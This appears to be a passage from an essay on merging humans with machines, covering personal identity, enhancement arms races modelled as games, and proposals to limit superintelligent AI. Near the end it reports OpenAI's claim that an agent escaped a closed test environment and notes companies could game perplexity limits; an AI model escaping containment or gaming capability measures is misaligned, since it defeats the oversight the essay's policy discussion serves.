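There is also a strong argument that people would not survive being copied into a computer and destroyed. Suppose a laboratory copies Dave's brain into a computer and leaves the original unharmed. Most people would say that the man who walks out is Dave, and that he keeps his house and friends. If the copy isn't Dave while the man is alive, it's hard to see why killing the man would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans toward thinking that people would survive being scanned and destroyed, but he would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that they would survive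 having their brains replaced gradually.

Philosophers' answers depend heavily on what they think makes someone the same person over time. The 2009 survey asked about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Chalmers reports that 67% of those who thought identity depends on psychological continuity said the person would survive, compared with 12% of those who thought it depends on the body or brain.

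All this concerns replacement parts that do exactly what the old ones did, but a merger that made someone freer would have to change what their mind does. Chalmers thinks people could survive gradual enhancement too, as long as each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. On this view, someone could survive even if their temper, ambitions and friendships changed month by month until they cared about nothing they had cared about at the start. Growing up changes people in a similar way, and people don't usually think a child has died because the adult wants different things.

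The philosopher Susan Schneider is much more worried. In a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. If microchips can't be conscious, using them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave something that acts like the person but feels nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, the person who remains after too many changes may be somebody else.

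Schneider mainly argues against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays to have his mind transferred to an android. The scan works, but he finds himself still ill and lying in the scanner while the android leaves to live his life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Patternists could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, but then the android isn't Jake, and anyone who pays for the transfer is buying a replacement instead of surviving as the android.

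This objection is stronger against copying than against merging. Someone with an implant has no duplicate and follows one continuous path. An implant that only adds to the brain leaves the original tissue in place, so even someone who thinks people are their brains could accept it. The risk grows as machines replace tissue or change the personality. Futurism's *Scientist* reports that Schneider has given the same warning about brain chips: "there will be a point at which you end your life". Nobody knows where that point is, so a cautious person would stop well before a full merger.

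*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* makes a more general objection. Transhumanists usually defend uploading and brain implants by saying that a person is just a pattern. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if this is true, personal survival isn't what matters. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman assumes that survival does matter, so it conflicts with the pattern view, which is the reason for thinking the change possible. More's argument can partly avoid this objection, because a smoker might want to quit for their children's sake. The objection is harder to avoid for anyone who hopes to enjoy the new freedom themselves.

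Doubts about survival may not stop people from merging. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these people are conscious or that they are still the same people. That acceptance would be enough for convergence even if Schneider were right, in which case those who merged to become freer would not survive to benefit.

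### Rights among unequal minds

Even if people survive merging with machines, doing so could weaken the rights that allowed it. The sociologist Steve Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, points out that transhumanists see morphological freedom as an extension of John Locke's liberalism. In 2015 Zoltan Istvan, the US Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate, took a Transhumanist Bill of Rights that included morphological freedom to the Capitol. This freedom would let people be whoever they want, as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's right to do the same.

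Fuller objects that Locke's theory depended on people having roughly equal natural powers. One person is stronger and another cleverer, but everybody is vulnerable in some way and needs other people. That gives each person a reason to agree to rules that protect the rest. If some people could make themselves far more capable and much less vulnerable, they would have less reason to keep the agreement.

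One reply is that the law already protects babies and people with severe disabilities, who have very little power. But the law protects them because many other adults insist on it, and none of those adults is strong enough to ignore all the others. Protecting many weak people from a few much stronger ones would probably be harder.

Voting might also stop working as it does now. If an upload can make a thousand copies of itself, giving each copy a vote would give one person's opinions a thousand votes. Fuller suggests borrowing a rule from the UK music charts, where 100 streams counted as one download. People who existed as software would then have to band together to have influence. The rule would protect biological people, but it would give up the principle that each person's vote counts equally.

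Locke also used the idea of a person to decide who is responsible for what. Fuller thinks transhumanists care more about being who they want to be now than about remaining the same person over time. Suppose someone signs a 30-year mortgage and then replaces most of their memories and ambitions. The bank will want to treat them as the same person, even if they disagree. A society of people who often remade themselves would need a rule about which earlier obligations still bind them, and that rule would limit how completely anyone could start again.

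### What people say they want

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that 78% of American adults would not want a brain implant that helped them process information better, while 20% would. Respondents also thought, by 56% to 13%, that widespread use would be bad for society rather than good. If the desire for freedom is going to lead people to merge with machines, we might expect more of them to want implants already.

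They had no general objection to putting chips in brains. The table shows how support fell as the purpose moved from medicine to convenience.

| Use of a brain implant | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people to move | 77% | 8% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |

In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center (2016) found that 32% wanted an implant that would greatly improve their concentration and ability to process information, while 66% did not. The questions differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that interest has fallen, but it gives no sign of growing demand. Results from other countries are similar. YouGov's *Computer chip technology* found that 20% of people across 17 markets would consider a brain chip. In Britain 79% would not, compared with 65% in Hong Kong and Singapore.

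People are more open to devices that don't require surgery. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep, Focus or Mood* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 Americans by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The 39% were still a minority, and wearing a headband that measures sleep doesn't amount to merging with a machine.

These surveys are weak evidence about what people will want in thirty years. Nobody can yet buy an enhancing implant, and people may change their minds when they meet someone who has one. Pew Research Center found that 13% of adults thought the idea would be good for society, compared with 19% of those who had heard of it, though most of that group still thought it would be bad. A fifth of American adults is also about 50 million people, plenty to start a market.

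The questions about processing information don't test More's argument directly, because More wanted people to control their feelings and habits. In the 2022 survey, 62% of Americans thought widespread implants would make people more productive at work, but only 24% thought they would improve people's decisions. People seem to think of the implants as tools for getting more done rather than for controlling themselves.

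A study of students is closer to what More had in mind. Sandberg reports that between 35% and 54% of them were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, memory and mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. They were least willing to change the traits they considered most important to who they were. The results don't refute More, because wanting to be kinder is different from wanting to be less angry. But they suggest that many people would use their freedom to get better at a few things and otherwise stay much as they are.

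### What the laws protect

Laws and official standards show a similar preference. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets. The ruling protected his data but did not establish a right to enhancement.

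American law mostly deals with employers and companies that collect data. Pew Research Center notes that some states have banned employers from requiring staff to have implants. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission has to rely on its general powers against unfair and deceptive business practices.

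California has considered going further. АПН's *Калифорнийские законодатели пытаются не дать нейроинтерфейсам превратиться в инструмент постоянного контроля людей* (2026) describes a bill, AB 1883, that would bar employers from using AI surveillance to detect or predict workers' emotions or to collect data from their nervous systems. It exempts safety uses and some defence, aviation and space work, and sets a fine of up to $500 for each violation. An employer might well accept a $500 fine for one very useful measurement, but not the fines for thousands of them.

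In November 2025, members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the broadest standard, a recommendation on neurotechnology. It isn't binding, and it aims to ensure people keep control over their minds and bodies (UN News, 2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that under the recommendation, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use the technology, and governments should ban any direct or indirect pressure to use it for enhancement.

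That protects people who refuse to change themselves, which is half of morphological freedom. UNESCO is much more cautious about the other half, the freedom to change. It wants broad access to neurotechnology, especially for health, but it also asks governments to prohibit enhancements that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Depending on how a government read "identity", this might rule out the kind of self-creation that More looks forward to.

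These measures are mostly meant to protect people from intrusion rather than give them access to enhancement. One reason may be that companies already collect brain data, while nobody yet sells an enhancing implant that a government could forbid. Protection could also make people more willing to merge. Someone who would refuse an implant their boss could read might accept one that was private by law and that they could turn off. In the 2022 survey, 59% said that being able to turn the effects on and off would make widespread use more acceptable.

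The same survey found that six in ten Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread. A government could easily apply UNESCO's proposed ban to an employer who ordered staff to get implants, but it would be much harder to apply it to one who said nothing and promoted the people who had them.

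## How competition can make enhancement hard to refuse

In *Why humans should merge with AI*, an April 2026 TED talk, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people will refuse brain implants for a while and then give in. "Someone you work with will get it first," Phoenix said. Others would hold out, as they once did with the smartphone, but "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

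In this forecast, competition makes enhancement hard to refuse without anyone breaking a law or giving an order. A choice is legally free if no authority punishes people for either option. An option can still be hard to refuse if people who say no end up clearly worse off than they were before anyone had it. Owning a car is legally optional nearly everywhere, but once a town's shops have moved to the ring road and the buses have stopped running, someone without a car is worse off than when nobody had one.

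Pressure to accept enhancement can come from customers as well as employers. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) mention a suggestion that many passengers and patients would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take drugs to stay alert. Jobs there would then go to people willing to take the drugs. Some American states have laws against requiring implants, but these would do nothing about customers who prefer staff with implants. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this kind of pressure to the way modern societies impose literacy, partly through compulsory schooling and partly by making life very hard for anyone who can't read. Few people object, and few feel they owe much to an adult who deliberately avoided learning to read. Bostrom and Sandberg think support for people who refuse other enhancements might shrink in the same way.

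### Two people and one prize

Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a prize worth 10. The more capable one wins it, and they split it if they are equally capable. Each can pay 2 to become enhanced. The table shows what Ana ends up with, and Ben's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Ben refuses | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | 5 | 0 |
| Ana enhances | 8 | 3 |

If Ben refuses, enhancing takes Ana from 5 to 8. If he enhances, it takes her from 0 to 3. She gains 3 either way, so she does better by enhancing whatever he does, and the same is true for him. Both enhance and get 3 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had refused. They are still equal and split the prize, but each has spent 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

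Refusing is legal in this game but impractical, because a lone refuser's payoff drops from 5 to 0. A promise to refuse wouldn't help much, since each player would gain 3 by breaking it, and an implant under the hair may be hard to spot.

With more competitors, some people give up on the prize rather than enhance. Suppose ten colleagues want the same promotion, worth 10, and enhancement still costs 2. The first to enhance is sure to win and comes out 8 ahead. Once four have enhanced, each has a one-in-four chance, worth 2.5, and comes out only 0.5 ahead on average. A fifth would break even and a sixth would lose on average, so about half the office never enhances and has no chance of promotion. Phoenix's forecast fits better if the firm dismisses anyone who can't match the enhanced staff, because then each holdout could save their own job by enhancing.

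People also respond to the advantage they expect, which may be larger than the real one. Scientific American's *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement* reports that 30% of Americans said they had used "smart drug" supplements at least once in 2017, although studies repeatedly find that these have a negligible effect on intellect. The figure seems to come from an online survey of volunteers, so it probably overstates use. Most people didn't take the supplements, however, and they seem to have lost little by refusing. A much more effective drug would be a better test of Phoenix's forecast.

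### When a machine wins the prize

Once an artificial mind enters that beats both Ana and Ben whatever they do, Ana gets 0 if she refuses and −2 if she enhances, regardless of Ben's choice. She no longer has a competitive reason to enhance, but she and Ben are both worse off than in the wasteful race, which left them with 3 each.

The motive would weaken well before machines won every time. Suppose the machine takes the prize with probability *p*, and otherwise Ana and Ben compete for it as before. Being enhanced is worth 5 to Ana if the machine stays out, so her expected gain from enhancing is

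$$5(1-p) - 2$$

This is positive only while *p* is below 0.6, so she does better to save her money once machines win more than 60% of the time.

If the prize is a job that pays 1 unit a year for ten years, being enhanced is worth half a unit a year, so it takes four years to cover the cost of 2 units. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI can complete would double about 13 times in those four years. Someone buying an implant to protect a career would have to be fairly confident that people with implants would still outperform machines after that.

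Competition therefore pushes people to merge with machines only while a merged human does better than both a machine alone and a person using the same machine through a screen, without surgery. This period may be short in some kinds of work, since in the experiments on human-machine teams, people already tended to make results worse when the AI was better at the task than they were.

The pressure to enhance could last longer in contests that machines can't enter. A phone would beat any human at chess, but people still play competitively because tournaments ban engines. Voters may want human politicians, and universities will presumably keep admitting human students. In such contests, Ana and Ben are back in the original game, and an implant could decide who wins unless the organisers ban implants too.

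### The enhanced rat race

People who gain an advantage from enhancement may not keep it for long. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each group of enhanced people soon loses out to a younger group with better enhancements. He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so the best one available looks clumsy within five years and may stop working within ten.

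This would matter much less if people could easily upgrade. Someone with a powered exoskeleton can buy a new one, and someone on a drug can usually switch to a better drug. But an embryo gets only one chance at genetic selection. Implants may work best in young children, whose brains adapt more easily, which is why doctors fit cochlear implants for deaf children as early as they can. Surgery on adults can leave scars or damage the nerves that the next implant would use. Cost is another obstacle, because the price of a given feature falls while the price of the best product stays about the same. A person who spends their life savings on one enhancement may never be able to afford the next. If the government paid, it would have to re-enhance the whole population every few years.

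Sparrow thinks people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near their peak ability relative to everyone else. In the rat race, this would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Someone who worked from 20 to 65 would then spend more than 40 years behind younger rivals, and would have good reason to work furiously during their short lead. Some people would end up worse off than if they had never enhanced themselves. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet, and whose implant stops working after its manufacturer goes out of business.

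People who don't care about rank would suffer too. Someone might improve their memory just for the pleasure of remembering, but they would still have to compete for jobs with people who have better memories. Longer lives would make this worse by adding later years in which they would have to compete.

Deciding when to enhance is hardest for parents. The longer they wait, the better the enhancement their child can have, but if they wait too long, the child misses out altogether. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can make them more intelligent. Whenever he decides the technology is good enough, parents who wait two more years will probably get something better.

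Sparrow concludes that it can be rational both to accept an existing enhancement and to wish that nobody could have it. Ana, for example, enhances herself whether or not Ben does, but she would gladly vote for a rule that stopped them both. Sparrow also rejects the idea, implicit in Phoenix's forecast, that a technology with a competitive advantage is bound to spread. Societies have often failed to build or use things their science made possible.

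How seriously to take the rat race depends mostly on how fast enhancements improve. Sparrow says that if progress took decades, people might accept falling behind, as they already accept being overtaken by younger workers. Biological enhancement is improving far more slowly than he fears. Implants might improve faster, and an implant that relied on outside computing could get better software without another operation, so merged people might stay up to date for longer than people with edited genes. But the improvements would then be in the outside machine, which people without implants could use too. Sparrow also doubts that people would accept implants that surgeons couldn't safely replace, especially when portable devices could do many of the same things, if less efficiently. Phoenix's holdouts might therefore keep up with their colleagues for years by upgrading their phones.

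### More than a contest for rank

A positional good is one whose value depends on other people not having it, such as the best seat in a theatre. If intelligence were purely positional, everything people spent on raising it would be wasted. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that most mental abilities aren't purely positional. A good memory is worth having even if everybody has one, and a person clever enough to solve a hard problem also helps people who couldn't.

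These benefits can change the result of the game. Suppose that being enhanced gives Ana an extra 1.5 unconnected with the prize and also gives Ben 1, and that his enhancement does the same in reverse. If both enhance, each ends up with

$$3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5$$

This is slightly better than the 5 each would get if both refused. In general, the race leaves them better off if each person's extra benefits total more than the 2 each gives up. But someone who refuses alone still drops from 5 to 1, so enhancement can be good for people on the whole and still be hard to refuse.

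It is hard to tell from existing data how large the wider benefits are. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women. Some of this gain probably comes from extra output, which makes society richer, and some from people getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If everyone gained a point, only the gain from extra output would remain.

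*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) mentions that people with higher cognitive ability cooperate more often in experiments based on the prisoner's dilemma. Enhanced people might therefore be better at agreeing to stop a race, although they would already have joined it by being enhanced.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement could become more valuable as more people have it, which economists call a network effect. In an interview quoted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he says that a computer is so valuable partly because hundreds of millions of other people have one. The only person able to read would have some advantages, but would live in a much poorer world than one with billions of readers. Buchanan expects something similar if hundreds of millions of people become cognitively enhanced.

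Network effects are a good reason to think widespread enhancement could make people better off, but they also make enhancement harder to refuse. Someone who couldn't read missed very little when few people could, but they miss far more in a country where jobs, medicines and government depend on written instructions. Similarly, if enhanced colleagues planned together using a method that others couldn't follow, someone who had refused enhancement would be unable to take part, even if nobody was competing with them.

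Sparrow adds that fast progress could reduce the benefits of enhancement, because people with different generations of enhancement might not be able to work together. His example is a bridge game, which adults can't enjoy if a young child joins in. Enhanced people might exclude others for a similar reason, without meaning them harm. He also suspects that feeling left behind could outweigh material gains, since average incomes in rich countries have risen without a matching rise in well-being. Economists still dispute that finding, so it is weak support for banning something that would make people richer.

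Much also depends on who can afford enhancement. Literacy and mobile phones began with elites and then spread to nearly everyone. When Andersen (2012), in *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, asked Buchanan whether cognitive enhancement would spread the same way, Buchanan replied that it depends on the technology. Brain implants and genetic engineering of embryos would presumably be very expensive, he said, and might cause serious inequality. GAO (2026), the US Congress's watchdog on public spending, still lists access as an open question about neural implants. Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans expected widespread implants to widen the gap between richer and poorer people, while 10% expected them to narrow it. If only the wealthy can race to enhance themselves, as Korinek and Stiglitz feared, most people won't face Ana's choice and will end up in the lone refuser's position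 without having refused.

### One kind of mind or many

Competition could push nearly everyone to merge with machines and still leave them very different from one another, or it could make everyone who merges much alike while millions of others stay out.

Nearly everyone adopted the smartphone, Phoenix's own comparison, and ended up with much the same thing. About a third of American adults owned one in 2011, and about nine in ten do now. Nearly all phones run one of two operating systems, because app makers write for the systems most people have, and people buy the systems with the most apps. Brain implants might follow the same path if their value came from working with other people's implants. In the Pew survey, 70% thought widespread use would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people.

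But a smartphone is relatively cheap, requires no operation, and can be left at home or replaced every few years. Its success shows how quickly a useful tool can spread when it is cheap and easy to adopt and becomes harder to refuse each year. Even so, about one adult in ten still goes without one. Implants would also become harder to refuse if Phoenix is right about colleagues, but they are far from cheap or easy to adopt.

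People who do enhance themselves are also likely to choose different enhancements. Bostrom and Roache point out that curing a disease helps most patients in a similar way, whereas the benefit of an enhancement depends heavily on a person's values and circumstances. Enhancements can also conflict. Stimulants that keep someone awake prevent the sleep in which the brain consolidates memories, so they might suit a nurse on night shifts but not a student learning a language. Competition can also reward people for choosing differently from their rivals. If every accountant buys the same implant, clients will pay less for whatever it does, and an accountant who is good at something else can charge more.

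Some groups are also likely to refuse more than others. Among highly religious Americans, 81% told Pew that brain chips for faster thinking would be meddling with nature and crossing a line, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. This difference could matter more than the national average, because people who refuse together can limit the disadvantages of refusing.

The Amish are the best-known example. These Christian communities, with about 400,000 members in North America, decide whether to allow a device by considering whether it would weaken the community. A district might allow a telephone in a shared booth but not in a kitchen. Their children usually leave school at about 14, and most choose to join the church as adults. In terms of the game, the Amish have found a way to make both players refuse. An Amish carpenter's neighbours have no tractors or laptops either,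 so nobody loses standing by going without, and a member who broke the rules would risk losing their friends and family.

The Amish still sell furniture to outsiders and buy land at market prices, and expensive land has pushed many of them out of farming and into workshops and building work. They also rely on exemptions in American law, including one that lets their children leave school early. So a community can refuse much of what others adopt and do well, as long as it has something to sell and a government that tolerates it, but a single office worker who refuses an implant has no such community.

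### Which kinds multiply

Bostrom argued that even if most people refused to upload, the few who accepted might come to dominate by multiplying faster. This argument doesn't carry over easily to merged humans, because part of a merged person is a biological brain, which nobody can copy like a file. Implants aren't inherited either, so a child of two people who have them must still choose whether to get one.

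Among biological people, those who refuse enhancement may well multiply fastest. Bostrom observes that modern people don't try to have as many descendants as they could. If they did, men would queue to donate to sperm banks, and couples in rich countries would have far more children than they do. He expects that if technology and society stopped changing, evolution would eventually favour people who want large families or dislike birth control, and that culture might produce larger families sooner by spreading ideas that favour having many children.

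The Amish already have such a culture, and their numbers double about every 20 years. The US population is about 850 times theirs, so if the rest of the population stayed the same size, the Amish would match it after just under ten doublings, or about two centuries. This is not a forecast, since growth rates rarely hold for that long. But it shows that the argument from multiplication gives no particular support to merging, because over days or months it favours minds that run entirely on computers, and over centuries it favours people with large families, whatever they think of implants.

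If both kinds of growth continued, a vast number of digital minds would live alongside a biological population increasingly descended from people who had refused to merge. The biological humans would still need land for their children, and they would have to outbid the digital minds for it.

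## Whether rules could keep a place for unaugmented people

Digital minds could outbid people for land only if the law let anyone buy it. A government could reserve some land for people, tax digital minds to support people, or stop developers from building such minds. These rules depend on somebody staying strong enough to enforce them.

### Changing which minds do well

Bostrom considers how to stop efficient but joyless minds from taking over, and rejects trying to prevent them from arising. Engineers could check every copy of a mind for errors, but minds also change when they learn or gain new abilities, and nobody could predict all the results. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical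 and ethical.

Bostrom's alternative is to change what it takes to succeed. Laws and customs already help determine who prospers, so a government could use them to favour eudaemonic minds, which are conscious and value things like friendship for their own sake. If uploads were outsourcing their thinking until nobody conscious was left, the government would tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept doing their own thinking. He prefers this to a ban because it would still allow outsourcing where it saved the most.

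The tax might not have to be very high. Suppose the favoured minds own a share *s* of all wealth, which grows at a rate *g*, while the efficient minds' wealth grows at a faster rate *G*. To keep the shares steady, the government must each year transfer this fraction of the efficient minds' wealth:

$$\text{tax} = s\,(G - g)$$

With growth rates of 3% and 30%, keeping the favoured minds at a tenth of the total requires an annual tax of 2.7%, and keeping them at half requires 13.5%.

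Bostrom doubts that private spending could achieve the same thing. A million people might want conscious minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else. Some conscious minds would also turn into the efficient kind, or have descendants who did, so the number of conscious minds would dwindle unless as many changed back.

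The scheme doesn't protect unaugmented people as such. An upload that enjoys parties would also qualify for the subsidy and might need far less land. A government that wanted to keep a place for unaugmented people would have to favour them specifically and persuade the uploads to help pay for it.

### Would it take a singleton?

Bostrom argues that sustaining such a policy would require a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he explains that it must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory.

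He reasons that a country that taxes its most productive minds to support others will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Its rivals will gain on it until it either drops the policy or no longer matters, and a country that expects this may drop the policy early. A singleton would not face this pressure because it has no rivals.

How soon this would happen depends on growth rates. In the example above, a country that keeps a tenth of its wealth with the favoured minds grows by 27.3% a year, against 30% for a rival where the efficient minds own everything. If the two start out equal, the first is half the size of the second after 33 years. If the efficient minds' wealth doubled every month, as in Hanson's economy of uploads, and the favoured minds' wealth didn't grow at all, the first country would fall to half its rival's size in less than 14 months.

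But keeping people comfortable could cost much less than keeping their share steady. Paying eight billion people $50,000 a year would take $400 trillion, more than three times what the world now produces. If output grew a thousandfold, the same payments would take about 0.3% of it. A rival that spent nothing on people and invested the difference would then need centuries to become twice as large as an economy that made the payments, even with growth of 30% a year. So Bostrom's premise is fairly convincing about relative loss but much less so about absolute loss, at least while $50,000 a year still covers housing.

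A country that falls behind also risks being conquered. Small countries survive beside large ones today partly because invading them is costly and they have allies. Those protections might not be enough against a rival that became a thousand times richer within a few years.

Bostrom's conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds because his definition of a singleton covers almost anything that would reliably end competition at the top. A world dictatorship would count, as would a democratic world republic, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. A treaty between the few countries that can make advanced chips might also qualify if it controlled enough and lasted.

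Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because people have gone from living in bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international alliances. The recent evidence is mixed, though, because the number of independent states has been rising. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

He also warns that a bad singleton might last forever if its surveillance and mind control were good enough. When one state turns cruel or ruins its economy, people can leave, neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to better-run places, but nobody could do any of this under a singleton.

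Having many states protects people against mistakes that some states avoid, but does little against a pressure that affects every state at once, which is how Bostrom thinks competition might work. The case for a singleton therefore requires some confidence that competition leads somewhere terrible. Bostrom says we don't know whether it does, and he treats what to do now as a separate question. Building a power that could become a permanent tyranny seems a poor response to a danger that may not exist. A treaty limited to chips or copying would be safer because countries could leave it, but that also means it might not hold.

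### Income, land or different technology

Korinek traces the danger to resources in fixed supply, such as land. His slides list three long-run remedies: a regular subsistence income for humans, a "human reservation" that gives them restricted property rights, and intervention to steer technological progress.

An income would be the easiest to start because governments already pay pensions. In April 2026, OpenAI asked the US government to tax profits from AI and create a wealth fund, according to The Rundown AI. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) doubted that government could distribute so much money well. It quoted a critic who thinks safety nets need a fundamental rethink because adding AI to the existing ones won't fix their flaws.

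The payment would have to keep up with the price of land and energy. If people receive $30,000 a year and pay $10,000 in rent, a tenfold rise in rents leaves them unable to afford a home, however cheap everything else becomes. Korinek notes that technology might reduce the income people need, but this is easier for food and medicine than for space. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom imagines most humans living on savings or state subsidies, very poor but with anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality.

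A reservation would give people land of their own, so they wouldn't depend on a new payment every year. In Korinek's model, the number of people that land can support is proportional to its area, so a reservation with a tenth of the land could support a tenth as many people, even if they never traded with a machine. The rules would probably have to bar the owners from selling, since artificial minds could offer them tempting prices. They would also have to limit long leases, because a 999-year lease is much the same as a sale.

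American history shows how such a reservation could fail. In 1887 Congress began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots and opening much of the remaining land to settlers. By 1934 Native Americans' land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Much of this loss was legal, because a law that reserves land for a weaker group protects it only until the stronger group changes the law.

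Korinek's remaining option is to steer technology. A government might fund new sources of energy or tools that make people's work more valuable, and discourage machines that only replace people. Officials would have to predict which inventions will help workers and which will replace them, and a tool that helps workers today may replace them once it can do the whole job. An advantage is that people could do much of the steering while they still understand the machines.

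Incomes and reservations need enforcement for as long as people want to live on them, even after machines become more capable than the enforcers. Korinek names two ways around property rights: brute force and using superior intelligence to extract income from others. His example is the computer virus, which uses electricity and computing time that it doesn't own. A human tax inspector couldn't follow the accounts of a company that makes thousands of deals a second, so the tax office would need capable machines of its own. People's incomes would then depend on whether those machines reliably acted on the office's behalf.

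### Limits on AI itself

People could avoid having to police superior machines by not building them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI research and development. Their book suggests requiring an international authority to monitor anyone who owns more than a set number of AI chips, which could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar now in Congress, has a similar aim. It would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers of other advanced AI would have to pause until a new federal agency had written rules for them. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also use export controls and seek agreements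 to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create*, reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, although several employees of leading AI companies support the bill.

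One objection is that the definition may be too broad. Public models already match people at many kinds of work, so a court might rule some of them illegal. An upload of an ordinary person might also be illegal, because it would be a computer system with human abilities. The bill would also restrict merger indirectly, because an implant could connect people only to the AI that developers were allowed to build.

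AI companies have proposed looser limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

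The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little overstated, since requiring proof of safeguards could delay a model for a long time. Constantin also reports OpenAI's claim that it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause somewhat weakened its competitive position. But a company that judges its own safeguards has a strong reason to find them adequate. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also want an international body that could slow development.

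It is also unclear who counts as "people" in this proposal. Altman said that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Suppose AI is allowed to be at most twice as capable as people, and then a thousand people get implants that make them ten times as capable. If regulators measured the limit against those thousand, AI could become twenty times as capable as everybody else. To protect unaugmented people, regulators would have to measure the limit against them and test them without AI tools. If people used AI tools in the tests, better AI would raise their measured ability and therefore the limit on AI.

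Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that companies could share. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then over *N* words

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words in a text, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

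Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three problems with using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't control.

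Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people, since even small language models from years ago predict text better than people do. Limits based on perplexity may still be better than limits on computing power alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity suits this purpose but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently.

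Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed some of its own work. Landymore reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 9% in 14 days, so the wait gives staff time to run checks but hardly slows progress.

Even a strict limit on how clever AI may be wouldn't necessarily keep people in work. A machine only as good as an ordinary accountant could still replace accountants if a company could run a million copies cheaply. To protect jobs, governments would have to limit the number of machines or what employers may use them for. The companies' proposals aim to keep people in control, not to protect their jobs.

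### Would merging need less control?

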